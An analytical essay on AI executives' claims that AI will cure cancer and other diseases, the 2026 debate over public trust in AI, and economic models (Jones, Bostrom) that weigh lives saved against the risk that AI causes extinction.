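# Curing Disease as an Argument for Building AI, and How Far It Persuades the Public

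## The promise that AI will cure disease, and what it is used to justify

Leaders of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often defend their work by arguing that more powerful AI will find cures for cancer, Alzheimer's disease and other illnesses that researchers have so far failed to defeat. The best-known statements come from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT; Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes a rival chatbot called Claude; and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

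The benefit argument is that society should accept or speed up a technology because of the good it will do. Applied to AI and disease, the argument is roughly that disease kills and disables people on a vast scale, and sufficiently capable AI will find cures sooner than people would alone, so society should let companies build such AI and perhaps help them build it faster. Whether that conclusion follows also depends on what else the same AI would do to the world, and on whether some other route leads to the same cures.

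People put the argument to at least three uses, and each needs a further assumption of its own.

The most modest use of the promise is to win public acceptance. The speaker wants people to tolerate AI rather than oppose it, which requires only that the good outweigh the harm. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Altman as saying in the autumn of 2026 that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism*, the Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic was telling potential investors its health and biology work would improve public sentiment about AI.

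A second use is to argue for light or slow regulation. The argument is that if a safety rule delays a cure by a year, the people whom the cure would have saved that year die. This holds only if a lack of AI is what is holding back the cure, and if the rule slows the relevant kind of AI. None of the leaders quoted below explicitly uses cures to argue for lighter rules, though Altman's remark about accepting bad things comes close. Amodei argues for more regulation, even though he has made the most emphatic medical promises of the three. He supports a supervisory body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms police themselves, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying in September 2026, "We need to slow down."

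The last use of the promise is to justify the money, land and electricity needed for data centres, the large buildings full of specialised computer chips where AI companies train and run their models. The companies need investors to pay for data centres and towns to host them. Justifying a data centre by a cure assumes that a shortage of computing power is a main obstacle to that cure. Altman has made this version of the argument at least twice.

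### Which AI, and what would count as a cure

"AI" refers to two different things in this debate. One is narrow medical AI, which does a single medical or biological task, such as reading mammograms. The best-known example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. Mapping one protein could take years, but AlphaFold predicted 200 million structures in one year, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

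Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. These models can discuss tumours, but they can also write software and draft contracts. When Amodei forecasts cures, he has in mind more advanced successors to these models, which he calls "powerful AI". *The Adolescence of Technology* defines powerful AI as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, and can do whatever a person can do through a computer. Superintelligence is more advanced still, and means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

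People can easily credit frontier AI with what narrow medical AI has achieved. AlphaFold is good evidence that AI can help biologists, but much weaker evidence that curing disease requires a general-purpose model, since DeepMind built it for one job. The online magazine The Argument illustrates the difference with a story told by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about a man who credited a personalised vaccine with curing his dog's cancer. ChatGPT helped the man find the people, machines and techniques he needed, but did not make the vaccine. That help was useful, but it differs from predicting a protein's shape, and both are far from an AI doing Nobel-level research on its own. Supporters of frontier AI expect general models to take over much of the scientist's job, including building narrow tools, so the two kinds of AI may converge, but until they do, a success for one does not automatically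 count as a success for the other.

The word "cure" is also ambiguous. Cancer is a family of diseases, and The Argument asks whether curing it would mean that it could never return, or that survivors would be as likely to be alive five years later as people who never had it. A promise to cure cancer is vague unless it specifies one of these meanings.

Medicine has stricter terms for whether a treatment works. A new drug first goes through preclinical testing, in the laboratory and in animals. Phase 1 trials then test whether it is safe in people, phase 2 trials look for early signs of an effect, and phase 3 trials test whether it works in large groups. Each trial measures an outcome, called its endpoint, such as deaths, tumour size or the level of a marker in the blood. The choice of endpoint matters because a drug can shrink tumours without lengthening patients' lives. These terms help readers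 judge how far a company's drugs have progressed. In February 2026, for instance, Fortune (2026) reported that Isomorphic Labs, the Google spin-off where Hassabis applies AlphaFold to drug design, had cancer drugs in preclinical testing, the stage before phase 1, and hoped to start clinical trials by the end of the year.

### The promises in order of date

Amodei made his medical case at length in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes that he made his timetable conditional on the arrival of powerful AI and described different goals for cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness.

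Hassabis reached a much larger audience in April 2025, when he told the American television news programme *60 Minutes* that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. Elsewhere in the interview he was less definite, and VentureBeat quotes him as thinking that "one day maybe we can cure all disease". He said that designing one drug takes on average ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. VentureBeat described this as a saving in drug development, but Hassabis had spoken of drug design. The difference is significant because the trial phases come after design.

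Altman's best-known statement came in a September 2025 blog post, "Abundant Intelligence". *Sam Altman* (2025), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reproduces the passage. "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute," Altman wrote, AI could work out how to cure cancer, or how to give every student on earth a personal tutor. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. "Compute" means computing power.) With too little compute, society would have to choose between the two, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build." He said OpenAI aimed to build a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week.

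The post appeared during a run of very large deals. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"* connected it with a planned $100 billion investment by the chipmaker Nvidia, and noted that Altman also expected more compute to drive OpenAI's revenue. That same week, Fortune's *Sam Altman’s AI empire will devour as much power as New York* (2025) compared the electricity his plans would need with the consumption of whole cities. Altman wrote only that AI would "maybe" find a cure, but he expressed no such doubt about the building plans. He also did not explain in the passage why cancer research would need ten gigawatts rather than one or a hundred.

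*Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), published by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, summarises an interview Amodei gave to *60 Minutes*. He said that AI working alongside leading scientists might speed up medical progress tenfold and fit the advances of the whole twenty-first century into five to ten years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". Fitting a century of progress into five years would actually take a twentyfold speedup. He hoped that AI would help find treatments for most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan.

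On 1 June 2026 Altman made the argument in Saline Township, Michigan, where OpenAI and its partner Oracle, a software and cloud-computing company, were breaking ground on a one-gigawatt data centre nicknamed The Barn. Bridge Michigan put the cost of the complex at $56 billion, and the local television station WXYZ expected it to be the largest data centre in the state. Altman told the gathering that gigawatts and tens of billions of dollars were hard to picture, then said, "This could very well turn into the site where cancer gets cured." WXYZ reported that nearby residents were divided over the project. OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026), a statement released the same day, lists the company's commitments to them. A cure for cancer is an odd thing to offer one township in return for the disruption of hosting a data centre, because the cure would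 benefit the whole world, including the township, wherever the data centre was built.

In a personal essay in September 2026, Amodei repeated that he expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic was by then preparing to go public. On 26 October it filed with the American securities regulator its registration statement, which describes the company to investors, and published with it a letter from its seven co-founders. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the medical passage, where the founders say they believe AI will greatly accelerate biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. Turner's other extracts show that the company warned investors in the same documents about biological weapons, economic disruption and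 high-tech surveillance states.

The boldest version followed on 10 November, when Anthropic began marketing the shares with a video of about 42 minutes. *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying of cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade." Doctors objected at once, and Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called the timetable impossible. Amodei tied the promise to safety, arguing that the company that handles the risks well will also have "the license to operate that society trusts".

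Other executives made similar forecasts that autumn. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026), Brockman predicted significant strides in biology and health, including the treatment of diseases, within 12 to 18 months. Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, thought AI might help conquer cancer within the lifetimes of people alive today. Brockman's forecast has the earliest date, but he predicted "strides", which are easier to achieve than cures.

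| Statement | Diseases named | Date promised | Audience | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, essay, October 2024 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, mental illness | Counted from the arrival of powerful AI | General readers | Conditional |
| Hassabis, *60 Minutes*, April 2025 | All disease | The next decade | Television viewers | "Could be"; "one day maybe" |
| Altman, blog post, September 2025 | Cancer | None | Blog readers, during a drive to finance data centres | "Maybe" |
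| Amodei, *60 Minutes* | Most cancers, Alzheimer's | A century's progress in 5–10 years | Television viewers | A hope, if AI works with leading scientists |
| Altman, Michigan, June 2026 | Cancer | None | Officials, business leaders, local press | "Could very well" |
| Amodei, essay, September 2026 | Most major diseases | 5–10 years | General readers | A stated belief |
| Anthropic founders' letter, October 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic and major infectious diseases | None in the sentence on cures | Investors | "Potentially" |
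| Amodei, share-offering video, November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, mental illness | Less than a decade | Investors | "Will be", softened by "I think" |

Amodei's forecast seems to have become firmer in two years. In 2024 the forecast period was to start when powerful AI arrived, and he had a different goal for each of four diseases. In the video the period started on the day he spoke, and he predicted that all four diseases would be things of the past. He may think that powerful AI is now very close, in which case the forecast is mostly the same but its deadline is nearer. The difference between the letter and the video is harder to explain that way, because Anthropic published them about two weeks apart. Perhaps lawyers reviewed the letter more closely than the conversation. The version with the firm verb and the date was the one that drew attention.

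Altman has avoided giving dates. In both of his statements he mentions cancer alongside a construction project and says the project might make a cure possible. Nobody can accuse him of missing a deadline, but his audience also can't tell how much closer any one data centre would bring a cure.

All of these speakers gain if people believe them. They may still be right, but their stake is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't stand to gain. Anthropic is at least open about the commercial side. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) describes the company's disease research as both a scientific ambition and a potentially lucrative business.

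### The quarrel of August 2026

While these promises were being made, the people making them began to disagree about whether they were useful, in an argument started by the investor Gavin Baker. According to a Ukrainian account, *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»* (Сизов, 2026), Baker said that Amodei's warnings about the dangers of AI had contributed to the American backlash against it, especially against data centres, and urged him to advocate more positively for his industry.

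Amodei answered on 15 August in a long post on X. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced the central passage. Amodei agreed that the public had a negative view of AI, but attributed this to a decades-old "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry, which a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not repair. He wrote that announcing AI will cure cancer had become a cliché and that "most people think it is deceptive." "The thing that will work," he wrote, "is actually curing cancer." He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

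*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei spoke of "early glimmers" of results in biology and medicine, and vowed to avoid empty promises and talk honestly about risks until there were real accomplishments. Less than three months later, he told investors that four major diseases would be gone within a decade. The two are compatible if he sincerely believes the forecast, since he would then not consider it an empty promise. But he had said that most people take this kind of statement for deception.

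*Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) cites an unnamed OpenAI employee who replied that the pharmaceutical industry constantly delivers medical advances yet remains among the least trusted industries. The employee said people would judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying, secrecy, how the gains are shared and who ends up holding power. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, argued in reply that the way forward was to make AI widely available.

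In a podcast interview with David Senra, released on 23 August, Altman said some people in AI were in effect offering the world cures and cheap goods in exchange for people's autonomy and their influence over the future, "in the name of safety". He called this "a terrible sales pitch" and mimicked it: "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts of a cure for cancer". In return, the peasants were to stop complaining and leave the decisions to others. The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down… OpenAI chief Sam Altman* has the fullest quotation of his remarks.

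Altman named nobody, but The New World and SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) both took him to mean Amodei. The New World also contrasted his mockery with his own argument for ten gigawatts. The charge of hypocrisy is only partly fair, because Altman had offered a cure as a reason to build in 2025, while his objection in 2026 was to offering a cure in exchange for obedience. If he did mean Amodei, his description was not very fair either. Amodei's post did not ask anyone to give up a say over the future. Amodei conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, and argued that courts and well-designed rules could restrain companies like his.

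In the same interview, Altman gave a second, rather different explanation for the industry's unpopularity. He said its leaders had "not done a very good job" of explaining the benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026), although he also thought some public scepticism about rapid change was healthy. According to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026), he complained that the industry had talked too much about extinction and lost jobs and too little about personal freedom. His example of a benefit worth explaining was a boom in people starting small businesses, rather than a medical advance.

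### What each diagnosis predicts

Altman, Amodei and their critics were really disagreeing about why many people dislike AI, and their explanations lead to different expectations.

If people oppose AI because its benefits have been poorly explained, a clear account of the medical benefits should make them noticeably more favourable to it, both in experiments that randomly assign people to read different messages and in real advertising campaigns. People who have heard little about medical AI should change their views most. Baker also blames the wrong message, and on his view fewer warnings should help as much as more good news. Evidence that large numbers of people already expect AI to help medicine but still oppose it would count heavily against this diagnosis.

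Those same people are what we would expect to find if the trouble is the public's loss of control. A person can believe every word about cures and still object to who makes the decisions, who collects the profits or who has to live beside the data centre. If so, medical messages should do little to raise support, even if people believe them, while giving people a real say or putting binding rules on the companies should do more. Altman's "dear peasants" speech is the most vivid statement of this view, and the OpenAI employee's list of grievances is the most useful, because researchers can ask about each item in a survey.

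Amodei blames undelivered promises, which also implies that advertising will disappoint, but for a different reason: people discount the promise because they have not seen the result. If he is right, trust should rise after a cure arrives, and perhaps a little after smaller successes that patients can feel. This can't be tested directly yet, because AI has not cured a disease. The closest available evidence comes from older technologies and industries that delivered some of what they promised. The drug industry is a difficult case for Amodei, because it has produced cures and still lacks the public's trust.

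## Whether expected cures justify building more powerful AI quickly

An argument can fail to persuade people and still be sound. Leaving aside what the public makes of it, the case for building powerful AI quickly because it will cure disease rests on five premises:

1. A shortage of intelligence is the main thing holding back cures.
2. More capable general-purpose AI would supply that intelligence.
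3. Narrow medical AI, in the hands of human scientists, would not do as well.
4. Each year of delay in building the more capable AI therefore costs lives.
5. The lives gained by hurrying outweigh the extra risk that hurrying brings.

Hardly anyone defends all five claims in one place. Amodei has written the fullest defence of the medical ones, but he has also said that "we need to slow down", so his support for the conclusion is qualified. Economists and philosophers have done most of the work on whether the gain would be worth the danger, and they tend to assume the cures will come and argue about the rest.

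### Whether a lack of intelligence holds back cures

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei starts from an idea in economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help once it has run out of planes. He applies this to intelligence, asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. He rejects the view that a superhuman AI would add very little, and also the view that it would solve everything within days, because experiments and hardware take time.

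Amodei identifies several things besides intelligence that limit progress in biology. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies in people take years. Good data are scarce because researchers struggle to isolate one biological effect from thousands of others. The body is also so complicated that nobody can reliably predict what an intervention will do. He grants that these limits lead many biologists to doubt that AI will help much, since a program that analyses bad data gets bad answers.

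He replies that the doubters have the wrong kind of AI in mind. He means a "virtual biologist" that does the whole job, including choosing the experiments, telling people or laboratory robots how to run them, and inventing new ways to measure things. An AI like that could collect the missing data.

He then argues that more intelligence would greatly help biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. These discoveries are usually tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR, a method of editing genes. The same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The successful projects were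 often small and short of support, so a lack of money does not explain the delay. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so a large number of AI researchers could pursue many at once.

Amodei guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He is "very skeptical" that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some discoveries have to wait for others, and because experiments take a minimum time and need repeating. *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's response to the essay, lists what Amodei expects, including the prevention and treatment of nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and the elimination of most cancers. Amodei says he drew up his list without "any rigorous methodology".

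The gene-editing tool CRISPR shows how slowly a tool can become a treatment. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could use it to cut DNA at a chosen place, but regulators did not approve a therapy based on it until late 2023. That therapy treats sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder, whose genetic causes scientists had understood for decades. If AI helped researchers invent ten times as many such tools, the number of cures would not necessarily grow tenfold.

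The most detailed reply to the promise of cures is *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026), which argues that intelligence is not the bottleneck. Emilia Javorsky is a physician who has worked on clinical trials and co-founded startups. She also directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, so she has an interest in the debate, as Amodei does through his company. The institute held a contest for internet memes about her essay, with a $500 gift card for the most popular, according to a forum post by mmfli.

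She opens by arguing that the world has already had an explosion of knowledge and that it did not produce cures. Medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and, by some estimates, 73 days in 2020, yet she says cancer mortality and the number of new drugs approved have barely changed. This is her weakest point. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke. A count of publications is also a poor measure of insight. The knowledge behind CRISPR, for example, sat unused for a long time until somebody saw what to do with it.

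Javorsky's argument about data is stronger. She writes that hospitals designed their electronic records mainly for billing, and that up to 70% of biomedical findings fail when other researchers try to repeat them. An AI trained on that literature would learn the mistakes along with the facts. A computer can work out good chess moves from the game's complete rules, but nobody has such rules for the human body. Closer study has also made cancer look more complicated. The standard list of its "hallmarks", the traits that cancers share, grew from six in 2000 to at least fourteen in 2022.

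Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, published in August 2026, gives the example of a researcher who wants to know why a tumour has stopped responding to a drug. The researcher can take a biopsy, but it yields only a few cells from one moment. Measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so the researcher can't watch those cells evolve. Tumour cells in a dish are easier to watch, but they lack the rest of the body. A virtual biologist might invent a better method, but people or robots would still have to carry it out. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots struggle with laboratory work, which involves many small decisions based on faint signals. If people have to do the experiments, the pace of research depends on the number of people and laboratories as well as the number of AIs.

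Javorsky's remaining complaint is that some drugs don't reach patients because they aren't profitable enough. She cites halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with AI and validated in 2020. Patients still can't get it, and she blames the low profits from antibiotics rather than the science, a problem that a cleverer drug designer would not fix. But low profits explain the shortage of antibiotics much better than the shortage of cancer cures, since drug companies earn a great deal from cancer drugs and compete hard to develop them.

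Amodei and his critics largely agree about the obstacles but disagree about how quickly intelligence could find ways around them. Amodei himself expects intelligence to be "initially heavily bottlenecked" by everything else. I think naming one bottleneck for all of medicine would overstate the evidence. Intelligence probably matters most in finding new tools and drug candidates, and least in proving that a treatment works.

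### Whether the AI has to be general

Amodei cites AlphaFold and AlphaProteo, a DeepMind system that designs proteins, as evidence that AI can solve hard biological problems. He acknowledges that both are narrow tools.

In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, Javorsky described models that detect breast cancer on mammograms, predict whether a new compound will be toxic, and help surgeons judge whether they have removed a whole tumour. Scientists, often in startups or universities, build each of these models for one purpose from carefully prepared data. She thinks the promise that superintelligence will cure diseases seems credible because of what these models can do.

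AlphaFold also had unusual advantages, as Transformer explains. DeepMind could train it on the Protein Data Bank, a huge and tidy collection of known structures. The desired answer was always a three-dimensional shape, and scientists already had ways to check it. Cancer research has no such collection. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and a treatment might be anything from a pill to a dose of living cells. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) reports a similar doubt from Kelsey Piper, a writer who expects AI to transform much else. She argues that language models do best at tasks where someone can verify the answer, and that curing cancer involves many tasks where nobody easily can.

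If narrow AI works only where somebody has already gathered the data and defined the question, it will run out of suitable problems unless somebody sets up new ones. Amodei would give that job to a general AI. But human scientists can do it too, and Javorsky wants to pay for what they lack, including a national collection of cancer data, trials that test several drugs at once, and better laboratory models than mice. She says 97% of cures in mice fail in people. The fair comparison is between more powerful AI and a serious programme of this kind using existing AI, because comparing powerful AI with no progress at all makes it look far more necessary than it may be.

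Javorsky adds that the race for superintelligence takes money from medicine. She expects private markets to spend $540 billion on building superintelligence in 2026, and she compares this with the National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion, 1.3% of that amount. Most of the $540 billion would not have gone to cancer research otherwise. She also claims that investors who used to back new biotechnology companies now prefer AI, so promising treatments go without funds. If this narrower claim is right, it is a stronger objection to building AI quickly than the budget comparison.

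### The ten-year timetable

A new drug usually takes ten to fifteen years to get from the first laboratory work to approval. Trials in people take six or seven of those years, and the regulator's review takes about one more. In November 2026, Amodei said that four major diseases would be relics in less than a decade, which means by late 2036. At the usual pace, the drugs needed for this would have to enter trials by about 2029, and most drugs that enter trials fail.

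Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to distinguish the benefit from chance. Trials of a drug with a dramatic effect need far fewer patients. He points out that regulators authorised the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 within nine months, and thinks two months would have been enough. He expects a delay of about a year from start to finish for very good drugs, with many going through the process at once.

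He is right about the number of patients. Proving that a treatment works generally takes about a ninth as many people if its effect is three times as large. But a smaller trial isn't always shorter, as Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, points out in Transformer. If the endpoint is whether patients stay in remission for five years, the trial takes at least five years, however good the drug is. Javorsky says much the same about the vaccines, noting that COVID-19 runs its course in about two weeks, while chronic diseases take decades.

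This matters more for some diseases than for others. Patients with the most aggressive cancers often die within a year, so if a drug kept nearly all of them alive, a trial would show it quickly. Testing a way to prevent Alzheimer's disease is much harder, because researchers would have to treat healthy people and wait years to see who became ill. Amodei and Teslo both want better endpoints, such as a blood marker that reliably predicts survival. Transformer notes that this is circular, because AI could help validate such markers only with data from trials that run at today's speed.

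Lauterbach called the timetable impossible. Constantin reports that Anthropic's founders say in their letter that the company's work can cut the writing of clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". That would save time on every drug, but it would not shorten the years that patients spend in the trial.

Still, "impossible" may be too strong a word for Amodei's timetable, since no law of biology rules it out. But it needs powerful AI to arrive soon, the drugs to work within a few attempts, the trials to be short and the treatments to reach patients quickly. Amodei is optimistic about the last step because he thinks medicine has a good record of using what it develops. Hepatitis C is a counterexample, because it persists years after a cure became available. According to notes accompanying Demsas, the modern drugs cure 95% of patients who take them, but two-thirds of patients do not get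 proper treatment.

The cancer researcher Trey Ideker gave a more modest forecast to Fortune (2025). He expects that by 2030 doctors will be able to match every patient to the best existing treatment, but he would bet against them being able to design a new drug on the spot by then for a patient whose tumour resists every existing treatment. He most wanted policymakers to connect the new computing power with the hospitals that hold the data.

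### What a year of delay costs

Suppose, though, that AI might bring the cures. About 9.7 million people die of cancer each year. If building AI a year sooner has a 20% chance of ending those deaths a year sooner, the expected gain is

0.20 × 9.7 million = 1.94 million lives.

The 20% has to account for all the doubts about biology. Someone might reach it by multiplying three probabilities: a 50% chance that more intelligence would produce the cures, a 50% chance that narrow AI would not have produced them by the same date, and an 80% chance that earlier AI brings the cures a full year forward rather than leaving them delayed in trials.

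Now suppose that hurrying also adds to the risk that AI kills everyone. With 8.2 billion people alive, the added risk that cancels the gain is

1.94 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.024%,

or about 1 in 4,200. This is the extra risk from going one year sooner, and the total risk from AI may be much larger. A person who puts the total at 10% should favour a year's wait if the extra safety work would remove even one part in 400 of it. A person who puts the total at 0.1% should wait only if the year would remove about a quarter of it. And if delay would make AI no safer, or more dangerous, the lives lost to it buy nothing.

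| Assumptions | Expected gain from one year sooner | Added extinction risk that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, 20% chance | 1.94 million lives | 0.024% |
| Cancer, 5% chance | 0.49 million lives | 0.006% |
| Cancer, certain | 9.7 million lives | 0.12% |
| All causes of death, 20% chance | 12.4 million lives | 0.15% |
| All causes of death, certain | 62 million lives | 0.76% |
| Cancer, 20% chance, counting life-years | 29 million life-years | 0.009% |
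| Cancer, 20% chance, counting people born in the next 1,000 years | 1.94 million lives | 0.0014% |

Counting other diseases strengthens the case for speed, but the gain is limited. Even if an AI were certain to end all death, building it a year sooner would justify less than one percentage point of added risk, because fewer than 1% of people die each year.

Counting life-years instead of lives usually weakens the case for building AI quickly, because cancer mostly kills older people. The table is based on the assumption that a person cured of cancer gains 15 years, while extinction would take 40 from the average person. If AI also stopped ageing, the person cured might gain centuries, but so would everyone else who survived, so the result would be roughly the same as when counting lives.

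Future generations make the largest difference to the comparison. Extinction would prevent all later births, which would number about 130 billion over the next thousand years at the present rate of about 130 million a year. A one-year delay in curing cancer would do those people almost no harm. Some philosophers think that never being born is not a loss to anyone, and they would leave future generations out of the comparison.

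The calculation also leaves out disasters short of extinction. If hurrying raised the chance of an AI-assisted attack that killed 100 million people by about 2 percentage points, the expected deaths would cancel the basic gain of 1.94 million lives.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has studied a broader trade-off between the benefits of AI and the risk of extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, begins with money alone. Suppose that using advanced AI makes each person's consumption grow at a rate g per year, but carries a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. After T years of use, consumption has grown from c₀ to

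c = c₀ × e^(gT),

and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Society should keep using the AI as long as

g ≥ δ × v(c),

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, then g/δ is 10, and society should use the AI until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. If the risk is 2% a year, g/δ is only 5, and society should not start.

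The time v takes to reach 10 depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra money, which Jones represents by γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of income is worth as much as the last, and society uses the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before. Society then stops using the AI after 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

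Cures change the result, because people do not tire of staying alive as they tire of extra money. Jones's second model has a single, immediate risk δ that AI kills everyone. If it doesn't, growth speeds up and the yearly death rate m may fall. With γ at 2 and Jones's other values, total welfare is proportional to

U = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g),

and the largest risk worth taking is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

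Jones assumes that without AI, growth is 2% and the death rate is 1%, which makes U equal to 325. Raising growth to 10% increases U only to about 342, which gives a cut-off of 4.9%. Halving the death rate as well increases U to about 458 and the cut-off to 29%. Jones also tries an extreme case in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once.

| What successful AI brings | Largest acceptable risk, γ = 2 | Largest acceptable risk, γ = 3 |
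|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 30.4% | 26.9% |

On these assumptions, a longer life justifies far more risk than unlimited wealth does, which is the best support the cure argument has from formal economics. But halving the death rate from every cause, which doubles life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years, is a much larger achievement than curing cancer, which causes about 16% of deaths. With a 16% fall in the death rate and 10% growth, the same equation gives a cut-off of about 13%. Even that is too high, because many people saved from cancer would soon face heart disease or dementia.

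The cut-offs also compare having the AI with never having it, so they do not mean that society should accept a 29% risk to get it a year earlier. Someone could agree with every number in the table and still want to wait ten years if the risk would fall in the meantime. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait until the risk can't go any lower. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to include pauses. A 2025 correction to the code showed that some pause was best in certain cases.

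The same distinction matters for future generations. If Jones gives the future more weight, the cut-off for infinite wealth with γ at 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation lives longer. But this result assumes that AI must be built now or not at all. If a safer AI could extend lives as much a few decades later, nearly all future people would still benefit, and concern for them would favour waiting.

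Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. He notes that many people feel extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

### Bostrom's model of timing

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. The patient may die during the operation, but will certainly die before long without it.

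He counts only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives and could expect to live about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, launching beats never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 33%. The startling 97% therefore comes from the assumption that AI ends ageing, which is a much bolder forecast than a cure for cancer.

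Bostrom then lets safety work reduce the risk while people go on dying. His assumptions imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and s is the speed at which safety work shrinks the risk. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, p is about 19%. Starting from a 20% risk, the best wait is about eight months, and starting from 50% it is 9.4 years. If safety work removes only 1% a year, the model favours launching at once even at 50%, because waiting achieves so little.

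These waits are much too short because Bostrom gives everyone the same constant chance of dying, which with 40 years left comes to 2.5% a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only 0.76% of the population a year, because most people alive are not yet old. Using 0.76% in the formula lowers p from 19% to about 6%. For a starting risk of 20%, the best wait then rises from eight months to about 11 years. The right wait is probably somewhat shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still years long.

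Later versions of the model give more reason to wait. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the wait from a 20% starting risk rises to 2.6 years, even with the high death rate. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to test. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore favours moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing, often for months or a few years, before releasing it widely.

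He also has practical worries about longer pauses. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, computer hardware might pile up and make later progress more sudden, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

In Bostrom's model, the medical case for hurrying to build superintelligence would weaken if specialised AI or ordinary research produced good treatments for ageing first, because fewer people would die during the wait. In one of his scenarios with a 50% starting risk, a large fall in the death rate lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3.

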